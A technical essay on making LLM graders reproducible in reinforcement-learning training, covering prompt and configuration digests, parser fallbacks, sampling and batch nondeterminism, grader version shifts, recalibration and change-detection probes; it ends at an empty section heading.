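A rendered prompt is the full text after the program fills the template's slots. A template digest should stay the same for the whole run, so it is easy to check. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluating models with graders, stores separate SHA-256 digests of the system prompt and the user template. It also records each setting's final value, including defaults, because a software update can change a default that nobody wrote down.

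A digest of the prompt template can't detect errors in the text inserted into it. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) describes a program that inserts "(missing)" when it has no reference answer. The researchers did this deliberately as a control, but if a faulty data file had the same effect in training, the grader would score without a reference while the template digest still matched. Similarly, *Rubrics as Rewards* gives every question its own rubric, so someone could raise the weight of one criterion in the bicarbonate question without changing the template or its digest.

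A digest of the rendered prompt covers the text the grader received. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), a randomized study, stores a digest of each request as sent, along with the name of the snapshot that answered. Because every response is different, the developer can't check these digests against a single correct value, and has to render each prompt again from its saved parts and see whether the digests match.

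| What changed | Template digest | Configuration digest | Rendered-prompt digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word in the instructions | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Temperature, parser or formula | Same | Changes | Same |
| One question's rubric in the data file | Same | Changes only if it covers the data | Changes |
| A bug that drops the reference answer | Same | Changes only if it covers the faulty code or data | Changes |
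| The provider's hosted model, under the same name | Same | Same | Same |

With an open grader, the developer can hash the rendered prompt after applying the chat template, which also detects changes to the template in the serving software. A hosted provider applies its own template where the developer can't see it, so the developer can hash only the request.

### The procedure

Before the run, someone reviews the configuration and records its digest as the approved one. Every machine that calls the grader then repeats the calculation:

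```
# At the start, and after every restart
config = load_grader_config()       # with all defaults filled in
for each text in config:
    convert to UTF-8 and one Unicode form
    replace all line endings with "\n"
canonical = to_json(config, sort_keys = true, spaces = none)
config_digest = SHA256(canonical)
if config_digest != approved_digest:
    stop the run

# For every response
prompt  = render(config, question, rubric, reference, response)
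reply   = call_grader(prompt, config)
verdict = parse(reply, config)
if verdict is invalid after the allowed retries:
    log the failure and give no reward
else:
    reward = combine(verdict, config)
    save(reward, config_digest, SHA256(prompt), reply)
```

The clean-up at the top prevents false alarms. Windows and Linux use different line endings, so without it the same prompt can have different digests on two computers. The program must also send the cleaned text to the grader. If it cleans only the copy it hashes, two machines can send different characters and still report the same digest.

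Settings pose a similar problem, which sorting solves. Developers often store them as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, and two programs may write the same pairs in a different order. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a single form for such data. Its rules sort the names at every level, remove spaces between elements and fix the format of numbers, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. Lists keep their order, which suits a grading prompt because the order of messages and examples is part of it. An "é" can be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the scheme doesn't unify the two, so the pseudocode converts the text to one form first.

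Here is a small configuration in the style of OpenAI's score_model grader:

```
{
  "type": "score_model",
  "model": "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14",
  "input": [
    {"role": "system",
     "content": "Give 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a similar meaning, 0 otherwise."},
    {"role": "user",
     "content": "Reference: {{ item.reference_answer }}\nAnswer: {{ sample.output_text }}"}
  ],
  "range": [0, 1],
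  "sampling_params": {"temperature": 0, "top_p": 1, "seed": 7}
}
```

The program sorts the names so that "input" comes first and "type" last, writes everything on one line and computes `<digest-A>`, which the developer approves. Later, a colleague changes "similar" to "equivalent" and nothing else. The program now computes `<digest-B>` and stops before it gives any reward.

That word could change what the policy learns. Suppose the reference answer is "a beta blocker", and four responses in a group of eight say "a blood pressure drug" while the other four are plainly wrong. A grader checking for a similar meaning might give the four vague answers 0.5, and GRPO would reinforce them with an advantage of +1. If the grader checked for an equivalent meaning instead, it might give all eight 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. A developer who wanted the stricter standard could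 approve `<digest-B>` to let the run continue, and the log would show which prompt produced each reward.

The example leaves out the grader's display name because renaming a grader shouldn't stop a run. If it's unclear whether a field affects scores, it is safer to include it, since a false alarm wastes a few minutes and an unnoticed change can spoil the run. The fingerprint should also include the parser code, either as source text or as a commit hash. OpenAI's Python graders make this simple because their configuration contains the program's full source.

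The developer can't hash the verdict format that OpenAI's service adds to score_model requests, yet OpenAI suggests naming the format's fields in grading prompts. If OpenAI renamed a field, an unchanged prompt would still use the old name.

### When the parser supplies the score

The fallback rule for unreadable verdicts can affect results without any record of its effect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of graders debated which of two responses was better, for up to three rounds. When a small grader, Qwen3-1.7B, debated a much stronger one, GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. But the program recorded every unreadable verdict in the first round as a vote for response A, and in later rounds it replaced unreadable verdicts with the previous verdict. It saved neither the raw replies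 nor a list of which ones were unreadable.

Part of the gain could therefore come from the parser. Suppose 20% of first-round verdicts were unreadable and A was the right answer in half of those cases. Defaulting to A would have scored 50% on them. If the graders then gave readable verdicts that were 90% correct, overall accuracy would rise by 8 points even if no grader changed its judgment. Yang and colleagues can't tell how often this happened without rerunning the experiment, and they present the result as a reason to keep better logs.

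Unreadable verdicts can be common. When Bellibatlu and colleagues had a Claude Sonnet model choose the more relevant of two passages, it refused in 25% of cases and gave a malformed answer in another 22%. In training, a rule that scored both as 0 would have determined almost half the rewards. Their program records refusals separately from malformed answers, which helps because the two need different fixes.

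Some fallbacks for failed grading mix two grading standards. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a changed grader from a changed system, rescored about 1,500 responses with a stricter prompt. A content filter blocked three of them, and the program kept their old scores. The researchers disclosed this, and three cases hardly matter, but the same rule would hide a much larger failure. *Evo-Bench* (2026) more safely retries badly formatted verdicts and reports any that still fail as grading errors instead of bad answers. A developer can count these errors during a long training run and stop the run if they become common.

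Parsers can also fail as the policy changes. Wang used a program to check answers against the known solutions, independently of the grader. At first it accepted only answers that followed a "####" marker. Some policies stopped writing the marker during training, so the program counted their correct answers as wrong. Wang had saved the responses and could rescore all eight affected runs with a more lenient parser. That parser still misread 17 of 300 answers in a later check, usually because another number followed the right one.

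### Prompt registries and locked specifications

A prompt registry is a shared store that keeps every version of a prompt under a name. Langfuse, a platform for monitoring applications built on language models, stores the grading prompt, the output format and optional model settings together. Marlies (2026) explains in *Manage LLM-as-a-Judge evaluators via the API* that saving a grader under an existing name creates its next version, and that active grading rules move to it automatically. This is convenient for monitoring an application, but in a training run it would act like a model alias, because a colleague who saved a new version would change the reward. That API was due to close in November 2026, after Langfuse introduced a replacement.

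The registry in *Who Drifted* is better suited to training. The code requests a grading prompt by version, such as "v1" or "v2-strict", and an unknown version causes an error. Arize, which sells monitoring tools, advises developers to store the prompt version with every logged call and to group scores by version instead of by date. A version number is easier to read than a digest and shows which prompt came first, but a digest shows whether someone edited the prompt without changing its version number, so it is safer to store both.

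Researchers have begun to use hashes to show that they didn't adjust a study after seeing its results. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge, hashed the prompts, the grader and the analysis code before scoring the test, then accepted result files only if the digest of the test data matched. Wang wrote a specification for each of seven stages and recorded its SHA-256 digest before that stage's training runs. In one stage, Wang also rechecked the digests before looking at the results.

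A locked specification can still have gaps. Wang's plan for that stage didn't say what would count as passing the test, so Wang borrowed a rule from the previous stage after the results were available, and disclosed this. A digest also has no date, so a researcher could write the specification after the run and hash it then. Publishing the digest before the run prevents that. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead relied on the commit history of their code, which shows that they added some thresholds about 70 minutes after saving the first grader's full results. They report those thresholds as not preregistered.

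## Why a pinned grader still gives varying scores

A grader can score the same response differently even when two requests have matching digests. Some of this variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each token, which developers can switch off for many models. The rest comes from rounding in arithmetic, which developers can control only if they run the grader themselves.

### Temperature

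Before each token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token it could output next. The serving software converts the logits into probabilities, and the temperature T determines how strongly it favours the highest one:

probability of a token = e^(its logit / T) / (sum of e^(logit / T) over all tokens)

Suppose "7" and "6" are the only plausible ratings, and the logit for "7" is higher by 1. The grader outputs "7" about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. Software handles a temperature of 0 by always taking the top token.

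*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured the effect by having a grader score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures, so a higher temperature made single scores noisier without much changing the grader's standard.

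Developers sometimes leave the temperature high by accident. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Responses close to the pass mark passed in some runs and failed in others. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on a single item was as high as about 50%.

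Tamba then made 690 calls under seven conditions, covering two providers and several sampling settings. Temperature 0 reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. Even when Tamba also restricted the grader to its single most likely token, one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs. The share would probably be much lower for ordinary responses. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a grader at temperature 0 gave the same label on a repeat run in 93% to 97% of cases.

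Graders differ in how much their scores still vary at temperature 0. Sunkavalli estimated that a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated essay scores. One grader became perfectly repeatable at temperature 0, but roughly half the variation remained for the mid-priced and premium models.

Many newer models don't offer a temperature setting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of 205 models had no working temperature control. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models reject the parameter, and Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject it or silently ignore it. Four of the nine graders in OpenAI's training service were o-series models.

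### Rounding and batches

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 three times and ends with 100. If it splits the sum between two processors, one adds 100 and 0.4 and gets 100, while the other adds 0.4 and 0.4 and gets 0.8. The total of 100.8 then rounds to 101.

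The order changes because servers process requests in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that software for graphics processors (GPUs) divides up its sums according to the batch size. It may split each sum across several processors to keep them all busy when there is only one request, but give each processor whole sums when there are many. The same grading request can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is.

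A pinned grader's scores can vary because the server batches each request with other users' requests, which the user can't see or control. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a language model normally computes exactly the same logits whenever the whole batch is the same. The unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish is therefore not the main cause, though it is a common explanation.

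These tiny differences can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

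A grader that reasons for a thousand tokens before scoring passes through many more near-ties between tokens than one that outputs only a rating. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Reasoning before scoring may therefore make a grader's scores less repeatable, even if it makes them better.

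Servers often save their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it for the next request with the same opening, which can also change the arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, which ruled out batching with other users, and reports that this reuse can still change the output, more so in quantized models. Graders are particularly exposed because every request begins with the same instructions. Results can also change with the number of GPUs that share a model, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, so that number belongs in the grader configuration.

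### Seeds

A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws used in sampling, but the rating can still change because the probabilities can vary between batches. Suppose a grader gives "7" a probability of 0.600 and "6" a probability of 0.400, and the software outputs "7" if its draw is below the probability of "7". If the seed always produces a draw of 0.599, the rating is 7. If a different batch lowers the probability of "7" to 0.598, the same draw produces a 6.

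For this reason, providers promise only limited reproducibility. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes seeded output as "(mostly) deterministic". Microsoft's *Reproducible output* promises only a best effort and says longer outputs are generally less repeatable. Both companies describe a system fingerprint, a code returned with the response to help developers notice when the provider has changed its setup.

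*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) compared a hosted model with a server the researchers ran themselves. When they repeated identical requests with the same seed, their own server reproduced 34 of 34 responses and the hosted service reproduced none of four. Four is a small sample, and the temperature was 1, so a service that silently ignored the seed would have produced the same result. The hosted responses included no system fingerprint, which could have helped explain the mismatches.

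Some services accept no seed. Amazon's service didn't accept one in Sunkavalli's study, and *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports 25 models that don't, in addition to the 33 without temperature control. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that the company has deprecated the parameter in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

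### Batch-invariant serving

Developers who run an open grader can use batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test with it, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Making output repeatable slows generation. In the lab's test with a small Qwen model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, also for a small model. Zhao and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns on models with hundreds of billions of weights, with up to 74% fewer tokens generated per second. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request that needed repeatable output to a batch of ten ordinary ones cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%, so a team that wants a repeatable grader should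 probably run it on a separate server.

CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, keeps most of the fast standard software and holds the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt alone, then fills empty places in later batches with dummy tokens. In their tests, this was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant serving. It works best when the server is busy, as it usually is during training, but can be slower than the batch-invariant method when only one request is active. It guarantees repeatable output only on the same hardware, software and number of GPUs.

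vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source serving programs, both support repeatable output. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta. It runs on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and its developers have tested it on model families including Qwen3, Llama 3, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. SGLang's *Deterministic inference* describes a mode that also works above temperature 0 if each request has a seed. When this mode runs with FlashInfer, a common component, it can't reuse saved work on a shared prompt opening, which could add a lot of computation for a grader with long instructions.

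A score depends partly on luck even when the grader's output is repeatable. If two equally good responses are worded differently, rounding may push one to a 7 and the other to a 6, and a repeatable grader will make the same error every time.

### Noise in a GRPO group

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) argues that a verdict may flip at temperature 0 because the grader rates two responses as about equally safe, so a flip isn't necessarily a fault. That is reasonable when a developer averages verdicts over a benchmark. Flips are more of a problem in training with GRPO, which divides the difference between each response's score and its group's average by the group's standard deviation. When the group's scores are close, this can turn a small random difference into a large one.

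Suppose eight responses all deserve 0.7, but the grader gives one of them 0.8 and another 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the two misjudged responses get advantages of +2 and −2, and the other six get 0. A response that beat its group's average by 0.4 would also get +2 if the standard deviation were 0.2. The size of the error hardly matters. If the two scores were 0.701 and 0.699, the standard deviation would shrink too, and the advantages would still be about +2 and −2.

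These errors mostly cancel over many groups, but they make learning less efficient, and the damage depends on how much the responses really differ. Call the standard deviation of true quality within the group q, the standard deviation of the noise in one score n, and the number of scores averaged for each response k. If the errors are independent, noise accounts for roughly this share of the variance in the advantages:

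noise share = (n² / k) / (q² + n² / k)

With n at 0.05, the shares are as follows:

| Real spread in quality (q) | One score | Average of 4 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.02 | 86% | 61% | 28% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging repeated scores helps a great deal when the responses differ moderately in quality. It can't help when they are equally good, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies whatever noise is left. Dr. GRPO omits this division, which keeps the updates from such groups small. A developer could also rescore a few responses to measure the noise, then skip any group whose scores vary no more than that, though this would also discard some real but small differences.

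### Averaging repeated scores

The number of repeats needed depends on how close the responses are. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for that pair, and an average of 11 votes was needed for a 95% chance of matching the verdict of all 50. The order of the responses also varied between trials, so position bias may explain some of the disagreement. By contrast, most of Sunkavalli's graders reached a conventional standard of consistency with one score per essay, and the rest needed two.

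The 29 pairs were deliberately close in quality, unlike the essays, which varied widely. A GRPO group is probably more like the pairs, since one policy wrote all the responses to one prompt. A group of eight has 28 comparisons, so 11 votes on each would take 308 grader calls per prompt. The repeated calls must also use different seeds, because a repeatable grader with the same seed would return the same verdict 11 times.

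Averaging repeated scores reduces their variation but doesn't correct the grader's bias. Saberidokht warns in *From weeks to a day*, an account of evaluation at Airbnb, that majority voting converges on the grader's own tendency. In Sunkavalli's results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays an average of 189 points out of 1,000 below the human reference. Across all the graders, repeated scores of one essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three scores would reduce that to about 25 but leave the 189-point gap.

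A deduction that is the same for every response doesn't affect GRPO training, but a grader's tendency to overrate some essays and underrate others does. In Sunkavalli's data, these essay-specific errors had a standard deviation of about 59 points, which was larger than the noise from repeating a call. Collecting more votes reduces only the noise.

### Reading the verdict's probabilities

Reading the probability of each possible verdict, instead of sampling one, removes sampling noise. If the grader assigns probabilities of 0.30 to 6, 0.55 to 7 and 0.15 to 8, the expected rating is 6 × 0.30 + 7 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.15 = 6.85. One call gives the value that many sampled ratings would average to. A rounding difference then moves the score slightly instead of changing it by a whole point.

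The grader's provider has to make these probabilities available. OpenAI's API has an option that returns them for each output token. The method also works less well if the grader reasons before scoring, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it happened to generate. Averaging over several chains of reasoning would fix this but would bring back the repeated calls.

Expected ratings also cause a problem in GRPO. If a grader gives eight similar responses a 7, the advantages are all zero and the policy rightly learns nothing. The expected ratings for the same responses might be 6.85, 6.86, 6.84 and so on, and dividing by the standard deviation would turn these differences into full-sized updates. Rounding the expected rating or omitting the division would limit this.

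### Storing and replaying verdicts

Storing verdicts lets a developer reuse them, but it doesn't make them less noisy. Saberidokht describes a cache at Airbnb that looks up each score by the example, the model's output, the grader configuration and the metric. If all four match an earlier call, the cache returns the stored score. This saved a lot of work because more than half of the outputs from competing models were identical.

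A cache is less useful in training, where most responses are new, and it can do harm. If a short answer gets a lucky 8 the first time, every later copy gets an 8 too, so the error favours that answer each time instead of cancelling out. Averaging several scores before storing the result reduces this risk.

Logging every raw verdict takes little storage and lets the developer test a corrected parser or a new reward formula without calling the grader again. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt produces 512,000 verdicts, or about 1 GB at 2 kilobytes each.

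Replaying the rewards of a whole run is harder because the policy must write exactly the same responses again. LMSYS showed that this is possible by running GRPO twice on a small Qwen model and getting identical training curves, which required repeatable sampling and fixed settings in the training software. With this setup, a team could save a hosted grader's verdicts and repeat the run exactly after the provider retired the grader. But even a new learning rate or a different type of GPU would break the replay.

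## What happens to scores when the grader is replaced

Scores from a pinned grader vary by chance between calls, but a new version of the grader can shift them systematically, even when the prompt and the responses stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured this shift with three pairs of open models (Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2), each model pinned by its revision hash. The graders scored research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the submissions' soundness and identified their flaws. Zhang and Yang set aside 48 proposals as an anchor set, a fixed set with trusted labels, and used a separate pool of 220 to 300 to measure how ordinary scores moved.

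| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average score (in standard deviations) | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors (in standard deviations) | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Ranking agreement, old version with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Ranking agreement, each version with itself | 0.70 and 0.68 | 0.70 and 0.82 | 0.34 and 0.76 |
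| Share of the top-30% selection that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The agreement figures are Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The newer grader was more lenient in two of the three pairs, though the Gemma shift is small enough that it could be zero. Three pairs are too few to show which direction is typical, but they are enough to refute the common assumption among developers that a newer grader is always stricter.

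### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a grader as a function:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the grader's assessment of a response on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b is a fixed offset, and g converts the total into the number the grader outputs. A new version of the grader can change w, b or g.

If only the offset b changes, every response's score rises or falls by the same amount and the order stays the same. A developer can then recalibrate by fitting a formula that converts old scores into new ones.

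If the new grader weights the criteria differently, the ranking of some responses changes. Suppose proposal A rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while B rates 5 and 8. A grader that weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3 gives A 6.8 and B 5.9. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, A gets 5.6 and B gets 6.8. No formula can convert the old overall scores into the new ones, because two proposals with the same old score may now deserve different scores. The developer has to rescore the responses with the new grader or keep using the old grader.

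If g becomes nearly flat, the new grader gives almost everything the same score. Recalibration can't recover the lost distinctions, so the remedy is to avoid the new grader, at least with that prompt.

Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen change as mainly a shift of origin and the Gemma change as one of order. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the highest third. Stretching the scale could produce that pattern without changing the order, so the rankings are better evidence. In their rankings, the two Gemma versions agreed with each other much less than either agreed with itself. Of the six models, Gemma 4's scores had the highest correlation with the reviewers' soundness ratings (0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others), so a change in order doesn't necessarily mean worse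 grading.

Such gaps may arise because the newer model knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts shrank it at least as much. The lists deliberately avoided evaluation and covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so an expert's notes might still have narrowed the gap.

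The hashes rule out a silent change to the models, which no study of hosted graders can do. But z is hidden inside the model, so the design can't show which criteria gained or lost weight. The versions may also respond to different features of a proposal. A language model compared the two versions' explanations for proposals whose score had moved by at least a point, and classified them as the same in substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral.

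### The collapse of Mistral-Small 3.2

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. A developer looking only at the average would have seen a moderately more lenient grader. All 252 verdicts that Zhang and Yang checked parsed correctly, and the explanations were specific to each proposal. When the model was asked to list defects without scoring, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, which its predecessor had not done. It could still recognize flaws, but its scores no longer reflected them.

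The collapse depended on the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation of the scores on the anchors was 0.31 with the original prompt and 0.53 with a paraphrase of the same rubric, compared with 0.94 for Mistral-Small 3.1. The paraphrase also reduced the share of anchors given the most common score from 90% to 65%. Changing the temperature made almost no difference. The collapse was also specific to the task. When the same two versions reviewed 48 pieces of code, the newer one was much more lenient but separated correct code from faulty code nearly as well as the older one. A prompt that works with one version of a grader may therefore fail with the next, even though its digest still matches.

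The collapse onto one score is a more reliable finding than the 59% change in the top-30% selection. Choosing proposals at random would have changed about 70% of the selection, but Mistral-Small 3.1 was already so noisy that it changed 38% of its own selection when it scored the pool a second time. After allowing for such noise, Zhang and Yang attribute 14 percentage points to the version change, compared with 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. That calculation implies a total change of about 34% for Mistral, not 59%. The difference probably comes from how the program chose among tied proposals, since 86% of pairs were tied.

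### Version changes in hosted graders

Sunkavalli's essay study lost one grader when Amazon restricted it. The study also compared five pairs of grader versions on the 977 Portuguese essays, and in all five the scores shifted by more than chance could plausibly explain.

| Change of grader | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
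| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter, while Opus's scores hardly changed at the upgrade where Sonnet's changed most. A developer therefore can't use the provider or the previous upgrade to predict how scores will shift. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, scores dropped by 133 points, but their correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, because correlation ignores a constant offset. A developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the drop.

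Sunkavalli predicted that scores would shift but that quadratically weighted kappa, a stricter measure of agreement with humans, would stay the same. Instead, kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases. It rose for Nova 2 Lite and fell for Sonnet 4.6, so a shift in average score can accompany a better or a worse match with human scores.

Part of any of these shifts could come from Amazon's serving software rather than the model, and their size may also depend on the prompt. Grading the same essays with a single overall score instead of the five-part rubric changed some graders' strictness by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. The 133-point drop was measured with one rubric on one platform and may differ with others.

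Yang and colleagues measured whether upgrades made single graders more accurate, comparing four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2, a hosted model. Moving from the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to the one with 4 billion raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a deliberately difficult set of paired responses. The same upgrade gave a smaller gain on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. No other upgrade gave a reliable gain after correction for the number of tests. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the 32-billion-weight model scored 77% and the 1.7-billion-weight model 78%.

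Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next, but the releases may not be interchangeable. Two graders that are each right 85% of the time could disagree on as many as 30% of pairs if they made different mistakes. The design also can't isolate the cause of any difference between releases, because MiniMax may have changed the data, training method and serving software together.

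### Likely effects on a policy in training

All three studies measured scoring and didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning, so the effects described here are inferences from how GRPO works.

A new grader that shifts every score in a group by the same amount should usually do little harm, because the shift cancels out when GRPO computes advantages. The shift matters if the grader changes partway through a group. Suppose eight responses all deserve 700 points out of 1,000, and a hosted alias switches from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 after the first four are graded. The last four might score about 133 points lower. GRPO would then give the first four an advantage of +1 and the last four an advantage of −1, even though all eight are equally good.

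If the reward depends on a pass mark, it also matters whether the new grader scores higher or lower overall. In Sunkavalli's study, with the pass mark at 600 points, 56% of all essays passed under the human reference but failed under Nova Lite. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, many groups would contain only failures, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

If a new grader version ranks responses differently, the policy is trained toward a different target. Gemma's agreement of 0.51 would mean, if there were no ties, that the two versions order roughly 25% of pairs differently, compared with 9% to 15% when one version scores the pool twice. Many of the extra reversals would be systematic, so they wouldn't cancel out over thousands of groups. The new target might be better, but a run that used it wouldn't reproduce the old run.

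Losing resolution in the scores would remove much of the training signal and distort the rest. If each score independently had a 93% chance of being the usual score, all eight responses would get the same score in 56% of groups, so every advantage in those groups would be zero. In another 34%, exactly one response would get a different score, and its advantage would be about +2.6 or −2.6. The policy would learn mostly from whatever occasionally caused the grader to give a different score.

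Zhang and Yang ran the experiment that came closest to a training test. A separate model revised 40 proposals over six rounds, using one grader's feedback. When that grader rescored the proposals with fresh random seeds, their scores had risen by 0.30 standard deviations. For 20 of the proposals, another model also made generic revisions without feedback. A grader from a different family rated the two sets of revisions about equally, so there was no clear sign that the feedback-based revisions were tailored to the first grader's quirks. But the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.26 standard deviations, and six rounds of editing optimize against a grader much less than thousands of updates to a policy's weights do.

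### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration can correct a grader's average score well with a modest number of human-scored essays, or anchors. Across Sunkavalli's graders, the typical error against human scores was 191 points before correction. Subtracting each grader's average error reduced this to 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line to 100 anchors reduced it to 154. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which more anchors couldn't remove.

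The same method can make scores from two versions comparable. Without it, a school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its students' results fall by 133 points even though their writing hadn't changed. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, and a single calibration would usually be accurate to within 13 points.

The anchors have to cover the range of scores that the formula will be used on. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 anchors, but it did not correct the average gap on other proposals for either Qwen or Gemma. Gemma 3 had scored all its anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate a slope, and the correction made the gap many times larger. A line fitted to 80 ordinary proposals corrected about 81% of the average gap for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma. Even a line fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the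 variation in gaps across individual proposals.

A straight-line correction with a positive slope has no effect on GRPO, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards. A curved correction can change the size of the advantages but can't restore the old grader's ranking of responses. Recalibration is still useful for comparing reward charts from different graders or keeping a pass mark at the same standard.

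### Identity probes

An identity probe is a short request that a developer repeats to find out whether a hosted model has changed. The most sensitive kind uses the probabilities of output tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a probe in which a program sends the letter "x", asks for one output token and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between calls, so the program compares averages over many calls.

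The researchers ran this probe hourly on 189 hosted models for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models hosted by various companies. They found none in 19 OpenAI models, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which Microsoft's training service permits as a grader. This is modest evidence that OpenAI's dated snapshots stayed fixed during the study.

Only 23% of the hosted models that responded in a survey by the same researchers returned probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a method that needs only the output text:

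1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one first token. At least two tokens are almost tied on these prompts, so a tiny change in the model can make one of them win every time.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each and store how often each token appears.
3. On a schedule, send each prompt three more times and measure how far the new answers differ from the stored ones.
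4. Treat a large difference that persists for days as a change.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different 14-billion-weight model. Hourly monitoring would have cost about 50 cents per model per year at the prices of the models in the study, most of which were cheap. The method needs suitable prompts, which the researchers found for only 78% of the 131 hosted models they searched.

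Neither probe can distinguish a new model from new serving software or show whether grades have changed. A harmless hardware change could trigger an alarm, while a change that affects only long outputs might not alter the first token. A probe is most useful as a low-compute signal to rescore the anchor set early.

### Building and using an anchor set

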